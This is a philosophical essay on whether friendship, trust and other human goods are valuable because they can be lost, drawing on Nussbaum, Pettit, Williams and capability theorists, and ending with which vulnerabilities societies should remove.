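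Betrayal requires trust, and friends trust each other with secrets. Whoever tells a secret gives the listener the power to repeat it. Someone who never gave anyone this power would be safe from betrayal but would have no close friends. Friendship therefore involves the power to betray, but it need not make betrayal likely, since a friend can have that power for decades and never think of using it. Aristotle says that a person who pretends to love someone for their character is worse than a forger of coins, because what he counterfeits is more valuable. Still, betrayal doesn't always end a friendship. Pinches, who writes as a Christian, goes well beyond what Aristotle would expect of anyone when he insists that even Hecuba and Polymestor could in principle be reconciled.

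### The friend who cannot leave

A friend may also just stop caring, without any deception or change for the worse. To see whether friendship could exist without this possibility, we can imagine a friend who can't leave. In a review of the philosopher Philip Pettit's book *The Robust Demands of the Good*, Hurley imagines a stranger permanently conditioned, by a procedure like the one in *A Clockwork Orange*, to favour him, perhaps more reliably than his friends do. Hurley says he might value the favours but wouldn't think he had gained a friend.

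He is surely right, but the stranger differs from a friend in several ways. He has no history with Hurley, and the procedure would have attached him just as firmly to anyone else. A better test changes only the ability to leave. Suppose Maria and Joan have been friends for twenty years. One night, without their knowledge, someone implants a device in Joan's brain that will restore her affection for Maria if it ever begins to fade. It doesn't fade, and the device does nothing. Joan now can't leave, but she feels and acts exactly as before and for the same reasons, and it would be strange to say that the friendship ended that night. (In 1969 Harry Frankfurt used cases like this to argue that people can be responsible for what they do even when they couldn't have done otherwise.)

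Suppose instead that after ten years Joan's affection does fade, and the device starts to work. Maria still gets the birthday calls and the hospital visits, but the device is now the reason for them. Joan has become like Hurley's stranger, and Maria has lost her friend without knowing it, since the device could not guarantee the friendship itself.

A friend must stay because of her regard for the other person, but she doesn't strictly have to be able to leave. A mother may be unable to stop loving her son, and this doesn't make her love defective, because the love itself is what holds her. But nobody can guarantee a friendship from outside, because once the guarantee is what keeps a friend from leaving, the friendship is over. In this limited sense, friendship involves exposure to the other person's withdrawal, even if neither friend is likely or even tempted to leave.

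The effect on the friendship depends largely on how the device restores affection. If it only reminded Joan of what she had always liked about Maria, it would resemble a good marriage counsellor, and the friendship might well survive. But Joan would then still be responding to Maria, and could leave if Maria became cruel. Aristotle says that a man who gives up an incurably wicked friend does nothing strange, because he had not befriended a man of that sort. Someone who would stay whatever the other person became is not attached to that person's character.

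### Reliable and free

The best friends are not those most likely to leave. Pettit argues in his 2015 book that giving someone friendship requires attending to their needs "robustly, not just accidentally". In Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Gwendolen falls in love with Jack, who has told her that his name is Ernest. However kindly she treats him, she hardly loves him now if she would stop caring for him on learning his real name.

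Pettit (2018) sets out the structure of such goods in *Defending The Robust Demands of the Good*, a reply to his critics. Love, for example, involves the "thin" benefit of care. To give love, a person must actually provide care and be disposed to provide it if circumstances were different. This disposition need only cover circumstances in which the other person still needs the care, no weightier reason stands in the way, and the lover is capable of giving it, so a friend who can't visit because she is in hospital herself isn't failing anyone.

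Pettit found it puzzling that people want their friends' care to extend to situations that will almost certainly never arise, which makes little sense if they only want to make care as probable as possible. He explains this by distinguishing probability from security. A vaccine is worth having because it makes an illness less probable. But people also want the law to protect them from neighbours who are perfectly good-willed, because otherwise their safety would depend on that goodwill. Similarly, a man may be in no real danger of losing his partner if he gains weight, but it still matters to him that she doesn't regard his weight as a consideration.

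Reliability is therefore part of what makes friendship good, which counts against the simple claim that friendship is better the more easily it can end. But Pettit accepts that falling in love can increase a person's total vulnerability and lead them to "renounce stoic self-sufficiency". Once two people depend on each other, each is safer if the other is loving than if the other is calculating, though both might have been safer still if they had never met. He also calls the loving disposition "discretionary", because people can drop it with impunity, and says that it may not last. A friend's care can be robust today, in that it would survive illness or poverty, even though the friendship may not exist in ten years.

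Ferguson (2018), in *On Love's Robustness*, finds a flaw in Pettit's account. Because people fall out of love, Pettit doesn't require care to continue in situations where the disposition to care has disappeared. Suppose a bad haircut would end A's care for B. Pettit's conditions imply that A doesn't love B now if the haircut would only block A's affection, but allow that A does if it would destroy that affection. The more fickle lover therefore passes the test, and so can a gold-digger, since losing the money would destroy the disposition to care. Ferguson concludes that care is loving because of the reason for it, and that robustness belongs to *being in love*, which he defines as a disposition to act for such reasons in a suitable proportion of situations.

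Pettit, replying to another paper by Ferguson, says that a gold-digger keeps the disposition to sponge even when there is no money left. This is a fair answer, but Pettit identifies the disposition by what the gold-digger is after, and so comes close to conceding that reasons matter most.

If people act freely when they act from what they care about, a friend can be both reliable and free. According to an ancient story, the tyrant Dionysius condemned Phintias to death, and his friend Damon offered to stand as hostage while Phintias went home to settle his affairs. Phintias could have stayed away, but he returned on the appointed day, and the tyrant was so impressed that he spared him. Damon could rely on Phintias because of what Phintias cared about, and Phintias acted freely for the same reason. Freedom and reliability conflict only if being free means being unpredictable. If soldiers had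 brought Phintias back in chains, Damon would have been just as safe but would have learned nothing about his friend.

In real life, people who can't leave are more often trapped by law or money than by a device. Pettit discusses Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband would dominate her however indulgent he was, because she can do as she likes only with his permission. Pettit wants the law to protect women, including by giving them access to divorce. But the freedom to leave can also be used to control someone. Federica Gregoratto, one of the critics he replies to, points out that a person whose care is needed can threaten to withdraw it unless the other behaves. Pettit agrees that legal rights alone don't solve this, since a woman with every legal protection may still be too anxious to please.

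### Fellow citizens and lovers

Nussbaum treats citizenship and friendship separately, and Pinches objects that Aristotle does not. Aristotle says that friendship seems to hold cities together and that lawgivers care about it more than about justice. He also calls agreement among citizens about their common interests "political friendship". Pinches sees the separation as a modern liberal habit. He cites Alasdair MacIntyre on E. M. Forster, who hoped he would have the courage to betray his country rather than his friend. MacIntyre thought that, in an Aristotelian view, anyone who can draw that contrast has no country. Pinches adds that the separation reduces Nussbaum's remarks on politics to the trivial point that people who campaign for a candidate may be disappointed.

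Pinches is right that friendship and political life are closely connected in Aristotle, since a city torn by faction is a bad place to keep friends. But he goes too far when he says that Nussbaum's arguments about them are the same. Aristotle says in chapter 10 that a man can be friends with many people as fellow citizens, but can't have friendships based on character with many. The losses differ too. An exile can sometimes become a citizen somewhere else, and a city usually survives the death of a citizen, whereas a close friendship ends when either friend dies. Nussbaum therefore has good reason to treat the two separately when discussing luck.

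Pinches also argues that the fragility Nussbaum wants belongs to erotic love (*eros*), not to Aristotle's *philia*. In his view, misfortune ends a friendship from outside, as when a friend dies, while erotic love can destroy the lovers from within. Nussbaum had already admitted in *The Fragility of Goodness* that *philia* is steadier and less violent than the love in Plato's *Phaedrus*. She went further in a 1988 lecture on Seneca's *Medea*, whose heroine kills her children after her husband leaves her. There she called love "a dangerous hole in the self" and said Aristotle was wrong to suppose that people can love and be sure of remaining virtuous.

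Pinches's contrast between love and friendship is partly right. Aristotle describes love as a sort of excess of friendship that a person can feel towards only one other, so a lover has more to lose at once. He also expects many love affairs to fail because one person wants pleasure and the other wants some advantage. But friendships can also fail because friends outgrow each other or discover that they were never friends in the way they thought. The contrast holds for Aristotle's ideal friends, whose good characters are stable and who know each other well. Few people have friends like that, and Hecuba didn't. Polymestor was her family's guest-friend, and his betrayal destroyed her as thoroughly as Jason's destroyed Medea.

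## Are some goods valuable because they can be lost?

The claim that some goods are valuable because they are fragile can mean three things. Exposure to loss may only be a risk people accept to get a good, as a merchant who ships wine to Egypt accepts the chance of a storm. It may be part of the good, as danger is part of courage. Or it may make the good worth more.

We can tell these claims apart by imagining that the risk is removed and asking what happens to the good. A merchant who learns that his ship is certain to arrive still has everything he wanted. A soldier who learns that the enemy has run out of ammunition can no longer be brave in walking towards them. If exposure is a source of value, removing the risk leaves the good in place but makes it less valuable, so a marriage would become less precious once both partners learned that neither would ever leave.

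The claims also have different practical consequences. If exposure to loss is only a drawback that comes with a good, people should reduce it wherever they can do so without damaging the good. If it is part of the good, some risk has to remain, but we still don't know how much, and not all added risk contributes to the good. A faulty helmet puts a soldier in more danger without making him braver. People have a reason to regret safety in itself only if exposure is a source of the good's value.

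### What Nussbaum says about fragility

Nussbaum makes all three claims, sometimes in neighbouring sentences. The easiest to accept is that risk is an unwelcome consequence of pursuing some goods. Pinches's essay in First Things reports Nussbaum's view that courage, political commitment and love of friends lead good people into danger far more often than bad people. A campaigner, for example, may go to prison while her timid neighbour stays at home. The campaigner accepts prison as a consequence of her politics, but she would gladly campaign without it.

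First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life* collects some of the best-known sentences from Nussbaum's *The Fragility of Goodness*. Nussbaum says that each of the main Aristotelian virtues seems inseparable from a risk of harm, and that courage requires a risk of death or serious damage. This makes exposure part of the virtue. She also seems to treat exposure as a source of value. She finds "a beauty in the willingness to love" someone despite love's instability, and says that a completely trustworthy love lacks this beauty. She adds that social virtue loses a valuable quality once uncontrolled events can't affect it.

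In the sentence about love, though, the beauty belongs to the *willingness* to love. Suppose a woman marries a man with a serious heart condition, knowing that she may soon be a widow. Her willingness is admirable and couldn't exist without the risk, but it doesn't follow that the marriage is better than it would be if he were healthy. If a surgeon offered to repair his heart, she would accept at once. People who love someone want that person to be safe, so they can't consistently treat the danger as worth keeping, even if it makes their devotion more beautiful.

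Nussbaum may have been thinking of a different danger, that the other person will stop loving. But someone who discovers that her partner is steadier than she feared has nothing to regret either. As Pettit argued, people want their friends' care to be robust.

The idea that risk adds value may owe much of its appeal to the fact that people often notice what something is worth only when they nearly lose it. A father whose daughter recovers from meningitis may stop working at weekends. She is worth no more than she was before she fell ill, and he would probably say that he had been neglecting her. The danger made him appreciate her more, which is a real benefit, but he could have gained it by paying attention earlier.

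In a 1988 television interview with Bill Moyers, reproduced in part in The Marginalian's *Philosopher Martha Nussbaum on How to Live with Our Human Fragility*, Nussbaum says that a good life is "more like a plant than like a jewel", and that its particular beauty is inseparable from its fragility. This could mean that anything with this beauty must also be fragile, or that the fragility is part of the beauty. The plant comparison seems to fit the first reading better. A living plant takes in water through tissues that can also dry out, but nobody thinks an orchid becomes more beautiful as a drought gets closer.

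In the same interview she says that you can be good only if events beyond your control could always destroy you morally. This is a very strong version of the claim that exposure is part of goodness. She has Hecuba in mind, whose readiness to trust was a virtue but also led to her ruin. But if we learned that a brave and generous woman would have stayed that way through any misfortune, we would hardly conclude that she had never been good. It is more plausible that trusting people usually run this risk than that they must run it to count as good.

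Nussbaum also warned Moyers against trying to "romanticize struggle and suffering". She advises caring about things in a way that leaves tragedy possible. Her everyday example is a parent whose important meeting clashes with a child's school play. Someone who could drop either commitment without regret would never be torn between them, but would not be much of a parent or a colleague. The example is convincing, and it requires only that caring about things exposes us to such conflicts, not that this exposure makes them valuable.

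### Odysseus refuses immortality

Nussbaum argues more fully for the value of human limits in "Transcending Humanity", an essay in her collection *Love's Knowledge* (1990). Bierson, in *And All Shall Be Changed*, describes the essay as developing a theme from the part of *The Fragility of Goodness* on Aristotle.

The essay starts from the *Odyssey*. *The mind of Odysseus in the Homeric Odyssey* gives the poem's opening lines in translation, in which Odysseus longs for his home and his wife while the nymph Calypso detains him. She holds him on her island for seven years and, in Magis Center's retelling of Book 5, offers him a life without ageing or death if he stays. Odysseus admits that his wife Penelope is mortal and less beautiful than the goddess, but he still wants to go home, even if he is shipwrecked again on the way.

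Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Odysseus can have an endless, ageless and comfortable life, and he chooses a mortal and dangerous one.
2. He chooses well, as most readers of the poem would agree.
3. A god's life leaves out some of what is excellent in a human life. Beings whom nothing can seriously harm have no use for courage and can't make real sacrifices.
4. So some human excellences need human limits.
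5. Anyone who wishes to be free of those limits is therefore wishing, perhaps without noticing, to lose those excellences.
6. So people should try to excel within human life and not to escape from it.

The conclusion depends on a distinction between two kinds of transcendence. Lele (2012), in *Of transcendence*, contrasts rising above the physical world with the "transcendence by descent" that Nussbaum endorses, in which people overcome their own weaknesses and flaws. *Judaism and Theology in Martha Nussbaum's Ethics* (2003) calls her kind of transcendence "internal" because it stays rooted in human life.

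Two runners illustrate the difference. One wants to run better and trains for years to take a minute off her best time. The other wishes she could be at the finishing line as soon as she thought of it, which means she no longer wants to run. Similarly, a jealous man might work at becoming less possessive, or he might wish that he never needed anyone.

Lele thinks there is also a third kind of transcendence, in which dissatisfaction with the whole world makes people want to change it, not leave it. Nussbaum's distinction gives little guidance about such people. The doctors who eradicated smallpox removed a danger that people had lived with for thousands of years, and nobody became less human. If human beings should respect some of their limits, we need to know which ones, and we can't learn that from the argument about Odysseus.

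#### Testing the premises

The first premise leaves out much of Calypso's offer. Odysseus could have immortality only by staying with her on a remote island, without his wife, his son or his kingdom, so he had good reason to refuse even if he wanted to live forever. An offer of immortality that he could take home and share with Penelope and Telemachus would be a better test of what he thought about mortality. Homer doesn't say how he would have answered that offer, and it is far from obvious that he should have refused it.

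Readers' wish for Odysseus to leave Calypso is weak evidence that he chooses well, because what people want from a story differs from what they want for themselves or their children. If he stayed, the poem would end in its fifth book. Similarly, people who enjoy murder mysteries want a murder early in the story, but they don't think murder makes life better.

The third premise is partly true. Bierson gives a good example of a virtue that depends on a limit. If we measure generosity by the giver's means, as Aristotle did, a person with infinite money could never be financially generous, because no gift would leave them with less. So a finite supply of money is part of this kind of generosity.

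But the Greek gods were less secure than the premise suggests. In the *Iliad* Diomedes wounds both Aphrodite and Ares, and two giants once kept Ares in a bronze jar for thirteen months. Prometheus, who is immortal, knowingly brings a terrible punishment on himself by giving fire to human beings, so he seems to have both courage and a capacity for sacrifice. Courage requires that something bad can happen to a person, but it need not be death.

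Aristotle made the same observation about the gods and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says it would be ridiculous to picture them making contracts, returning deposits or facing dangers bravely. He infers that the gods contemplate, and that the human activity most like theirs is the happiest. Nussbaum can reply that we want a good life for beings like us, as she did in arguing that a happy solitary would not be one of us. But a god's life isn't necessarily worse because it lacks some human excellences. A life could lack courage and be better in other ways, especially if courage is valuable only because the world is dangerous.

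### Virtues that answer to evils

Firefighters can be brave because buildings burn. But nobody should start a fire to make them brave, and a city would not be making a mistake if it fireproofed its buildings so well that its fire brigade had nothing to do. Bierson counts firefighting among the skills that matter only because people are mortal. Aristotle similarly says that just punishment is virtuous but that no city should hope to need it. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher, thought the same about compassion. He preached that in heaven it "will happily be lost", because there will be no miseries to pity.

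This is the strongest objection to Nussbaum's argument. If we grant that courage is valuable and needs danger, then people in danger have reason to be brave. But that doesn't give anyone a reason to create danger or leave it in place, unless courage amid danger is better than safety without courage. Brave people don't usually think it is; firefighters, for example, try to put fires out.

Bierson's example of an athletics coach shows why defending danger by appeal to courage is circular. A coach can justify a gruelling practice by pointing out that it builds endurance for competitions. But if that endurance were useful only for more gruelling practices, the athletes would have no good reason to do any of them. Similarly, someone who says danger is good because it makes people brave, and bravery is good because it helps people face danger, hasn't yet given a reason to want either.

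A defender of Nussbaum could answer that courage is worth having for its own sake, not just as a tool. Bierson, following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, treats whether we value something for its own sake as a separate question from whether its value depends on circumstances. Bach's concertos are worth hearing for their own sake, although they would be worthless to us if no one could hear. A man may treasure a letter for its own sake because it was the last one his father sent him before dying. Courage could likewise be good in itself for creatures who face danger.

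This is a fair defence of courage, but it does little to justify danger, as the letter shows. The letter is precious because the father died, yet the son would gladly give it up to have his father back. Even where loss or risk makes something more valuable, it may give no reason to want the loss or keep the risk.

Bierson wants to show that virtue would still matter in a heaven without death or suffering. He suggests that philosophers looking for the value of virtue have been wrong to ask only what virtuous people do about misfortune, because virtues also affect what people enjoy. A generous friend is pleased to hear about your promotion, while an envious one may become bitter. If Bierson is right, generosity would still be valuable in a world without poverty, so nobody needs to preserve poverty to keep generosity valuable.

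Whether people need some hardship while growing up to *become* brave or generous is a separate question. It depends on how character develops, so an argument about what courage is can't settle it.

### Love and trust are not remedies

Nussbaum's best reply to the firefighter example is that love and trust don't exist to fix a problem. A firefighter can go home when the fire is out, but friends don't part just because both are healthy and well off. Aristotle gave much the same answer to those who thought happy people need no friends.

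The reply is right about love, and it also shows how some of the exposure to loss that love brings is different. A friendship ends once the friend's own regard is no longer part of what keeps her from leaving, as in the case of the friend who cannot leave. Her friends can therefore lose her because she has a mind of her own, which is not an evil but much of what they like about her. Taking that away would remove something good, whereas fireproofing a building removes only a danger.

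The claim that exposure is part of a good survives the objection here, because the exposure comes from something good. But friends also lose each other to cancer, war and moves for work. These dangers are like fires. Friendship doesn't need them, and anyone who cares about friendship should be glad if they disappeared.

Trust is harder to classify, because people use it as a remedy. They trust one another partly because they can't check everything themselves. Bierson borrows an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which parents rely on someone's promise to look after their children if the parents die. The promise is a great comfort, but the parents would much prefer to bring up the children themselves. When trust makes up for something people lack, they lose nothing important if they gain that thing and no longer need the trust.

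Trusting a friend or spouse also means treating them as someone whose word counts. A man who could read all his wife's messages would not need to take her word about them, but the marriage would not be better for it. Nussbaum told Moyers that people who stop trusting anyone retreat into their own comfort or revenge and no longer live a human life. She exaggerates, since plenty of suspicious people lead recognisably human lives, but they miss much of what other people could give them.

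This kind of trust gives someone the power to betray us, but a greater chance of betrayal doesn't make the trust more valuable. If it did, we would have more reason to tell our secrets to unreliable people than to reliable ones.

### Whether human values need death

Death is the hardest case. It deprives people of everything at once, yet several philosophers have argued that people would have nothing of value without it.

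#### Williams and the tedium of immortality

Bernard Williams's 1973 essay on the Makropulos case takes its example from a play by Karel Čapek, which Leoš Janáček turned into an opera. Elina Makropulos has taken an elixir that has kept her at the age of forty-two for three hundred years. She has become bored and indifferent to everything, so she stops taking the elixir and dies. *Mortality & Immortality*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Cape Town, sets out Williams's argument as a dilemma:

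1. Living forever is worth choosing only if the person who lives on is still oneself and the life remains attractive.
2. If a person's character stays much the same, endless repetition will eventually make life unbearably boring.
3. If it keeps changing enough to prevent this, the person alive in the distant future will no longer be the one who chose to live forever.
4. So immortality is not worth choosing.

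The claim about boredom is doubtful. In reply to Williams, John Martin Fischer points out that people tire of some pleasures after one or two tries but happily return to others, such as music, good food, sex and the company of friends. Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa cite psychological research that distinguishes boredom with a particular situation from a habitual lack of interest in life. Repetition causes the first, but the second, which Elina suffers from, seems to depend mainly on a person's psychology.

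The claim about change is doubtful too. Most eight-year-olds would be bored by what they will love at fifty, but they have good reason to want to reach fifty. Williams can answer that the changes over ten thousand years would be far greater. But if they come gradually, it is hard to say when a person stops having a reason to want the next year.

Williams's argument shows at most that people can use goods up, not that goods are valuable because people can lose them. Samuel Scheffler notes that, on Williams's view, an immortal's boredom comes from what they have already done, so someone who lived for a very long time and then died would eventually be just as bored.

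#### Scarce time

A different argument is closer to the claim that exposure to loss is a source of value. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl thought that immortals could legitimately postpone every action forever, so it would never matter whether they did something now. Scheffler argues in *Fear, Death, and Confidence* that although it is reasonable to fear death, we need to die to stay confident that our activities are worthwhile. He thinks this confidence depends even more on other people living on after us. Elsewhere he says that limited time forces people to set priorities, and that without that limit they might not be guided by ideas of value at all.

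*Mortality & Immortality* distinguishes two things Scheffler might mean. The first is that immortals would stop *seeing* things as valuable, which would be a defect in the immortals, since they would be overlooking something real. The second is that things would stop *being* valuable, but it is hard to see why they would, since a joke, for example, is no less funny because the listener has endless time to hear others.

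Frances Kamm has a good answer to Frankl. She argues that how we live each moment matters because we should respond properly to the people and things around us. If a friend is crying in the next room, we have reason to go to her because she is crying, however much time we have left. Immortals would also have deadlines because, as Niko Kolodny observes, only one person can be the first to discover something. They might face fewer hard choices between two good things, but Jeff McMahan rightly says that this is seldom a misfortune for someone who can have both.

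#### Nussbaum's change of mind

In *Mortal Immortals*, a chapter on the Roman poet Lucretius first published in 1994, Nussbaum (2009) argues that death is part of many human goods. She says removing human limits, and mortality in particular, would "bring about the death of value as we know it". On her account, courage is a way of acting in the face of death. Moderation manages the appetites of people whom excess can make ill and eventually kill. Justice and generosity deal with food and other things people need to live. If children could survive without parents, and citizens without a city, human relationships would become optional and playful, like those of Homer's gods.

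Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, replies that people who couldn't die could still suffer horrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin and separation from those they love, so they could still show something very like courage. Children would still need parents to protect them from injury, and whether people could live decently would still depend on resources being distributed fairly. A failed marriage might matter more to immortals, because the unhappiness could last much longer.

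Jones goes further than Nussbaum and claims that nobody could love an immortal as we love each other. Loving people means being concerned about their well-being, and he thinks we are so vulnerable to harm because we can die. *Mortality & Immortality* answers that someone who can't die may still suffer, perhaps endlessly, which gives the people who love them more to worry about. Jones's view also seems to imply that nobody would owe an immortal fair treatment, which is hard to believe.

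Bierson partly agrees with Nussbaum. He thinks the gods might be disposed to act bravely if they were ever in danger, but he doubts they would have much reason to care about this disposition, just as he doesn't care that he can't hunt with a spear. He also thinks courage becomes less important as life gets safer. This is probably true, but the firefighter objection already covers it, since people in a safer world are still better off even though they need less courage.

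Nussbaum has since abandoned the argument. In "The Damage of Death", the opening essay of the 2013 collection *The Metaphysics and Ethics of Death*, she criticises the views of "a younger Martha" (reported in Soifer's 2017 review). She now accepts that an immortal could struggle against pain, weakness, poverty, injustice and other people's bad conduct, which she calls "limit enough to give the virtues their point" (quoted in *Mortality & Immortality*). She also disagrees with Williams about boredom. Many Americans are too rushed to give anything proper time, and she thinks they would find *more* meaning in each activity if they weren't. According to another review of the collection, she holds that most deaths are bad for people because they interrupt projects that those people cherish.

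Her remaining doubts about immortality concern its effects on other people. If only the rich could live forever, it would be unfair. If everyone lived forever and kept having children, the planet would become overcrowded. If they stopped having children, nobody would raise a child or enjoy the ties between generations. She says people who wanted this last arrangement would be "parasites", since their own elders had raised and taught them. *Mortality & Immortality* replies that the difficulty mostly disappears if immortality is open to everyone but only a few choose it, while the rest go on having families.

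Whoever is right about overcrowding, the argument from it differs in kind from the earlier one. "Mortal Immortals" treated death as part of courage and justice. The new argument is that people must die if others are to keep having children in a world with limited room, and grandparents' deaths could make that room without making their grandchildren any more precious.

This change of mind also weakens "Transcending Humanity". If pain and injustice provide enough limits for human excellence, it doesn't need death, and by the same reasoning it doesn't seem to need any other particular evil. If people removed all these evils, courage might no longer be useful, and Butler would accept its loss just as Butler would accept the loss of compassion. But people would still need patience, tact and honesty, because their friends would still be free to disagree with them, disappoint them or prefer someone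 else's company.

### A friendship in numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers can illustrate how these claims bear on decisions about risk, though nobody can really measure a friendship this way.

Suppose a friendship has a value of 10 to someone if it lasts and −6 if they lose it, and the chance of losing it is 0.2. Its expected value is then 10 × 0.8 − 6 × 0.2 = 6.8.

The friends could reduce the risk to 0.05 by living nearer to each other, seeing a doctor in time or learning to apologise. The friendship itself stays the same, so its expected value rises to 9.2. One friend could instead reduce the risk to zero by taking away the other's freedom to leave. If that makes the relationship worth only 5, its expected value is also 5, because there is no chance of loss.

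| How the friends deal with the risk | Worth if it lasts | Chance of loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do nothing | 10 | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| They reduce it by ordinary means | 10 | 0.05 | 9.2 |
| One friend loses the freedom to leave | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The safest arrangement is the worst of the three because of how it reduces the risk and what this does to the friendship. If both friends could stay free and still be certain of keeping each other, the expected value would be 10, higher than anything in the table, so the risk has no value of its own.

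Someone who thinks that exposure is a source of value will object that the friendship's worth should not stay at 10 when the risk changes, because it may be worth more at a risk of 0.2 than at 0.05. But for the riskier friendship to be the better choice, its worth would have to rise from 10 to more than 13. Becoming four times as likely to end would have to make the friendship over 30 per cent better while it lasted, and it is hard to think of a real friendship like that.

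The result depends heavily on the figure of 5. If losing the freedom to leave reduced the relationship's worth only to 9.5, the constrained friendship would rank above both alternatives. The calculation therefore can't show that freedom matters. The reason for choosing a low figure is that the company and help of the friend who cannot leave no longer express any regard.

Even with a figure of 5, the constrained relationship has the higher expected value once the risk to the free friendship exceeds about 31 per cent. A lonely person who has lost one friend after another might therefore prefer it without miscalculating.

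## Which vulnerabilities a society should remove

Fireproofing a building protects the people inside without taking anything away from them, but guarding against the loss of a friend by forcing them to stay can end the friendship. People can remove few dangers on their own. No individual can build a city's sewers or run its courts, so people's exposure to bad luck depends heavily on laws and public spending.

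### What a lawgiver can supply

Aristotle says in *Politics* (Book 7) that everyone wants to live well, but some people lack the means, either by nature or through bad fortune. He expects the lawgiver to supply a good deal. No citizen should go short of food, and the city should stand on a healthy site with its own water. If it has too few springs, it should have large cisterns for rainwater, so that an enemy cannot cut off the supply.

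Aristotle also wants the city to have walls. Some people thought a city that claimed to be brave should do without them. He calls this view out of date and compares it to leaving a house without walls for fear that the people inside will become cowards. He counted courage among the main virtues and knew that it needs danger, but he didn't think this was a reason to leave a city open to attack.

Part of the supply still depends on luck. Aristotle says in chapter 13 that the lawgiver must find some things already in place and can only pray that fortune provides them, whereas the citizens' virtue depends on knowledge and choice. Fertile land is one example. But the boundary between luck and policy moves as people learn more. Aristotle's lawgiver could already store rain, but he could do nothing about smallpox, which vaccination has since eradicated.

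In her 2001 *Preface to the revised edition* of *The Fragility of Goodness*, Nussbaum explains that the book was mainly about the gap between being a good person and managing to live a flourishing life. She had since become much more interested in political philosophy, and she now stresses that injustice, hunger and neglect cause much of people's vulnerability, and that nobody should accept these as tragic necessity. If a child dies of cholera because the city never built a sewer, the parents have suffered bad luck, but somebody also failed to prevent it, and comparing human life to a delicate plant does not excuse that failure.

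### Securing the opportunity

Nussbaum's answer is the capabilities approach, which she and the economist Amartya Sen developed. A *functioning* is something a person does or is, such as reading or being well nourished. A *capability* is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Nussbaum holds that a government should secure a decent minimum of certain central capabilities for every citizen and leave adults to decide what to do with them.

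Sen's standard example is a rich man who fasts for religious reasons. He may be as badly nourished as a man who is starving because he cannot get food, but he could choose to eat. The government should get food to the starving man and leave the fasting man alone.

Wolff and de-Shalit (2007), in *Disadvantage*, point out that a person's "capability set" contains alternative *combinations* of functionings. They imagine someone who can afford either a theatre ticket or a good dinner, but not both. Officials who asked about each separately would conclude that this person could eat well and could also see plays. People might therefore seem to have every capability on a government's list while being too poor to use more than a few of them at once.

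Securing people's capabilities leaves them free to take risks they choose. A government that secures the opportunity to be healthy can pay for hospitals and avalanche forecasts and still let people climb mountains. If it insisted on health itself, it would have to ban mountaineering and long fasts. A government can also outlaw forced marriage and make divorce available without deciding who marries whom. Nobody could secure the functioning of being loved, because love has to come from the other person.

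Wolff and de-Shalit think the fasting man has had too much influence on the theory. They are right that rich people who starve themselves are rare, and that policy-makers worry far more about people who damage their health or refuse paid work. But a government still needs the distinction between functioning and capability to protect climbers and smokers without running their lives.

### Insecurity

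A person can have food, a job and a home today and still be badly off because she may lose them tomorrow. Wolff and de-Shalit take one of their main examples from Sen. In the Sundarban forest of Bangladesh and West Bengal, very poor people collect wild honey, which sells for a decent price in the city. Tigers kill fifty or more of them every year. An official who recorded only whether the collectors eat would miss their main disadvantage, which is that they risk their lives to get food.

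Wolff and de-Shalit are concerned with risks that people run because they have no reasonable alternative. On their account, people are disadvantaged when their functionings are insecure against their will, or when they can secure one functioning only by endangering another in a way that other people don't have to. They don't think life should be free of risk. Starting a relationship is risky, and having children more so, but it would be odd to call either a disadvantage.

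Insecurity is a harm in itself, distinct from the loss that people fear. Consider a tenant who lives for years under threat of eviction but is never evicted. She sleeps badly, and she sees less of her children because she has taken a second job to build up savings. She also puts off having another child, which Wolff and de-Shalit call "planning blight". In the worst cases, people in her position stop planning altogether, even in parts of their lives that they control.

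Wolff and de-Shalit also hold that people can be disadvantaged by risks they know nothing about. This is harder to accept when the harm never happens. If a landlord privately considers evicting someone and then forgets about it, the tenant seems to have lost nothing. A government doesn't need to settle this question, because it makes rules for thousands of tenants, and some of them will lose their homes.

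Insecurity can also spread from one part of life to another, as when someone loses a job and soon cannot buy food. Trying to protect one thing can also put another at risk. Wolff and de-Shalit describe Bedouin families in the Negev desert whose wells were polluted by sewage and chemical waste from nearby settlements and industries. Their children's route to school crossed a contaminated gorge, and the alternative was a road with heavy traffic. The families could not afford to move and had nowhere nearby to go, so they had to accept one danger or the other to keep their homes. They also cite a report that one in five Israeli families could not guarantee their children proper nutrition in 2002–3. To keep buying food, many families went without medical supplies or continuous electricity.

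In England and Wales, people on low incomes use private cars much less than richer people but are more likely to die in traffic accidents. Wolff and de-Shalit suspect that poorer people drive older and less well-maintained cars.

Wolff and de-Shalit report in *On Fertile Functionings* that Nussbaum has since adopted the idea under the name "capability security". It requires governments to do more than the simple version of her approach does. A food programme that may close next month feeds people today, but they can't rely on it when they plan ahead.

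Wolff and de-Shalit keep how well someone is doing separate from the chance that it will last. Suppose one worker is certain to earn £20,000 next year, while another has an even chance of earning £40,000 or nothing. Both have an expected income of £20,000, but only the first can safely sign a lease. It is better to record the level and its security separately. The same problem affects the invented figures for friendship given earlier, which include the harm of losing a friend but leave out the harm of spending years worrying about it.

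### Where vulnerability comes from

Governments also need to know what makes people vulnerable. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, divide vulnerability into three kinds:

- *Inherent* vulnerability comes from having a body and from needing other people. Everyone can fall ill and grieve.
- *Situational* vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances. After a flood, an insured family in a rich country may need help for a few weeks, while a family in a poor country may never recover.
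- *Pathogenic* vulnerability comes from abusive relationships or political oppression, and also from protective measures that backfire.

They also distinguish a standing possibility of harm from a present danger. All women who can become pregnant could suffer life-threatening complications in childbirth, but a pregnant woman's actual danger depends on things like her health and whether she can reach a hospital.

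Knowing whether a vulnerability is inherent or situational can help a government decide where to act, but it doesn't show whether the vulnerability is worth removing. Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013) note in *Vulnerability* that vaccination can permanently remove an inherent vulnerability to a disease. They also acknowledge that the two kinds overlap, since people's health depends partly on their income. Vulnerability to measles and vulnerability to a friend's rejection are both inherent, but only the first is worth removing, because the second is part of friendship.

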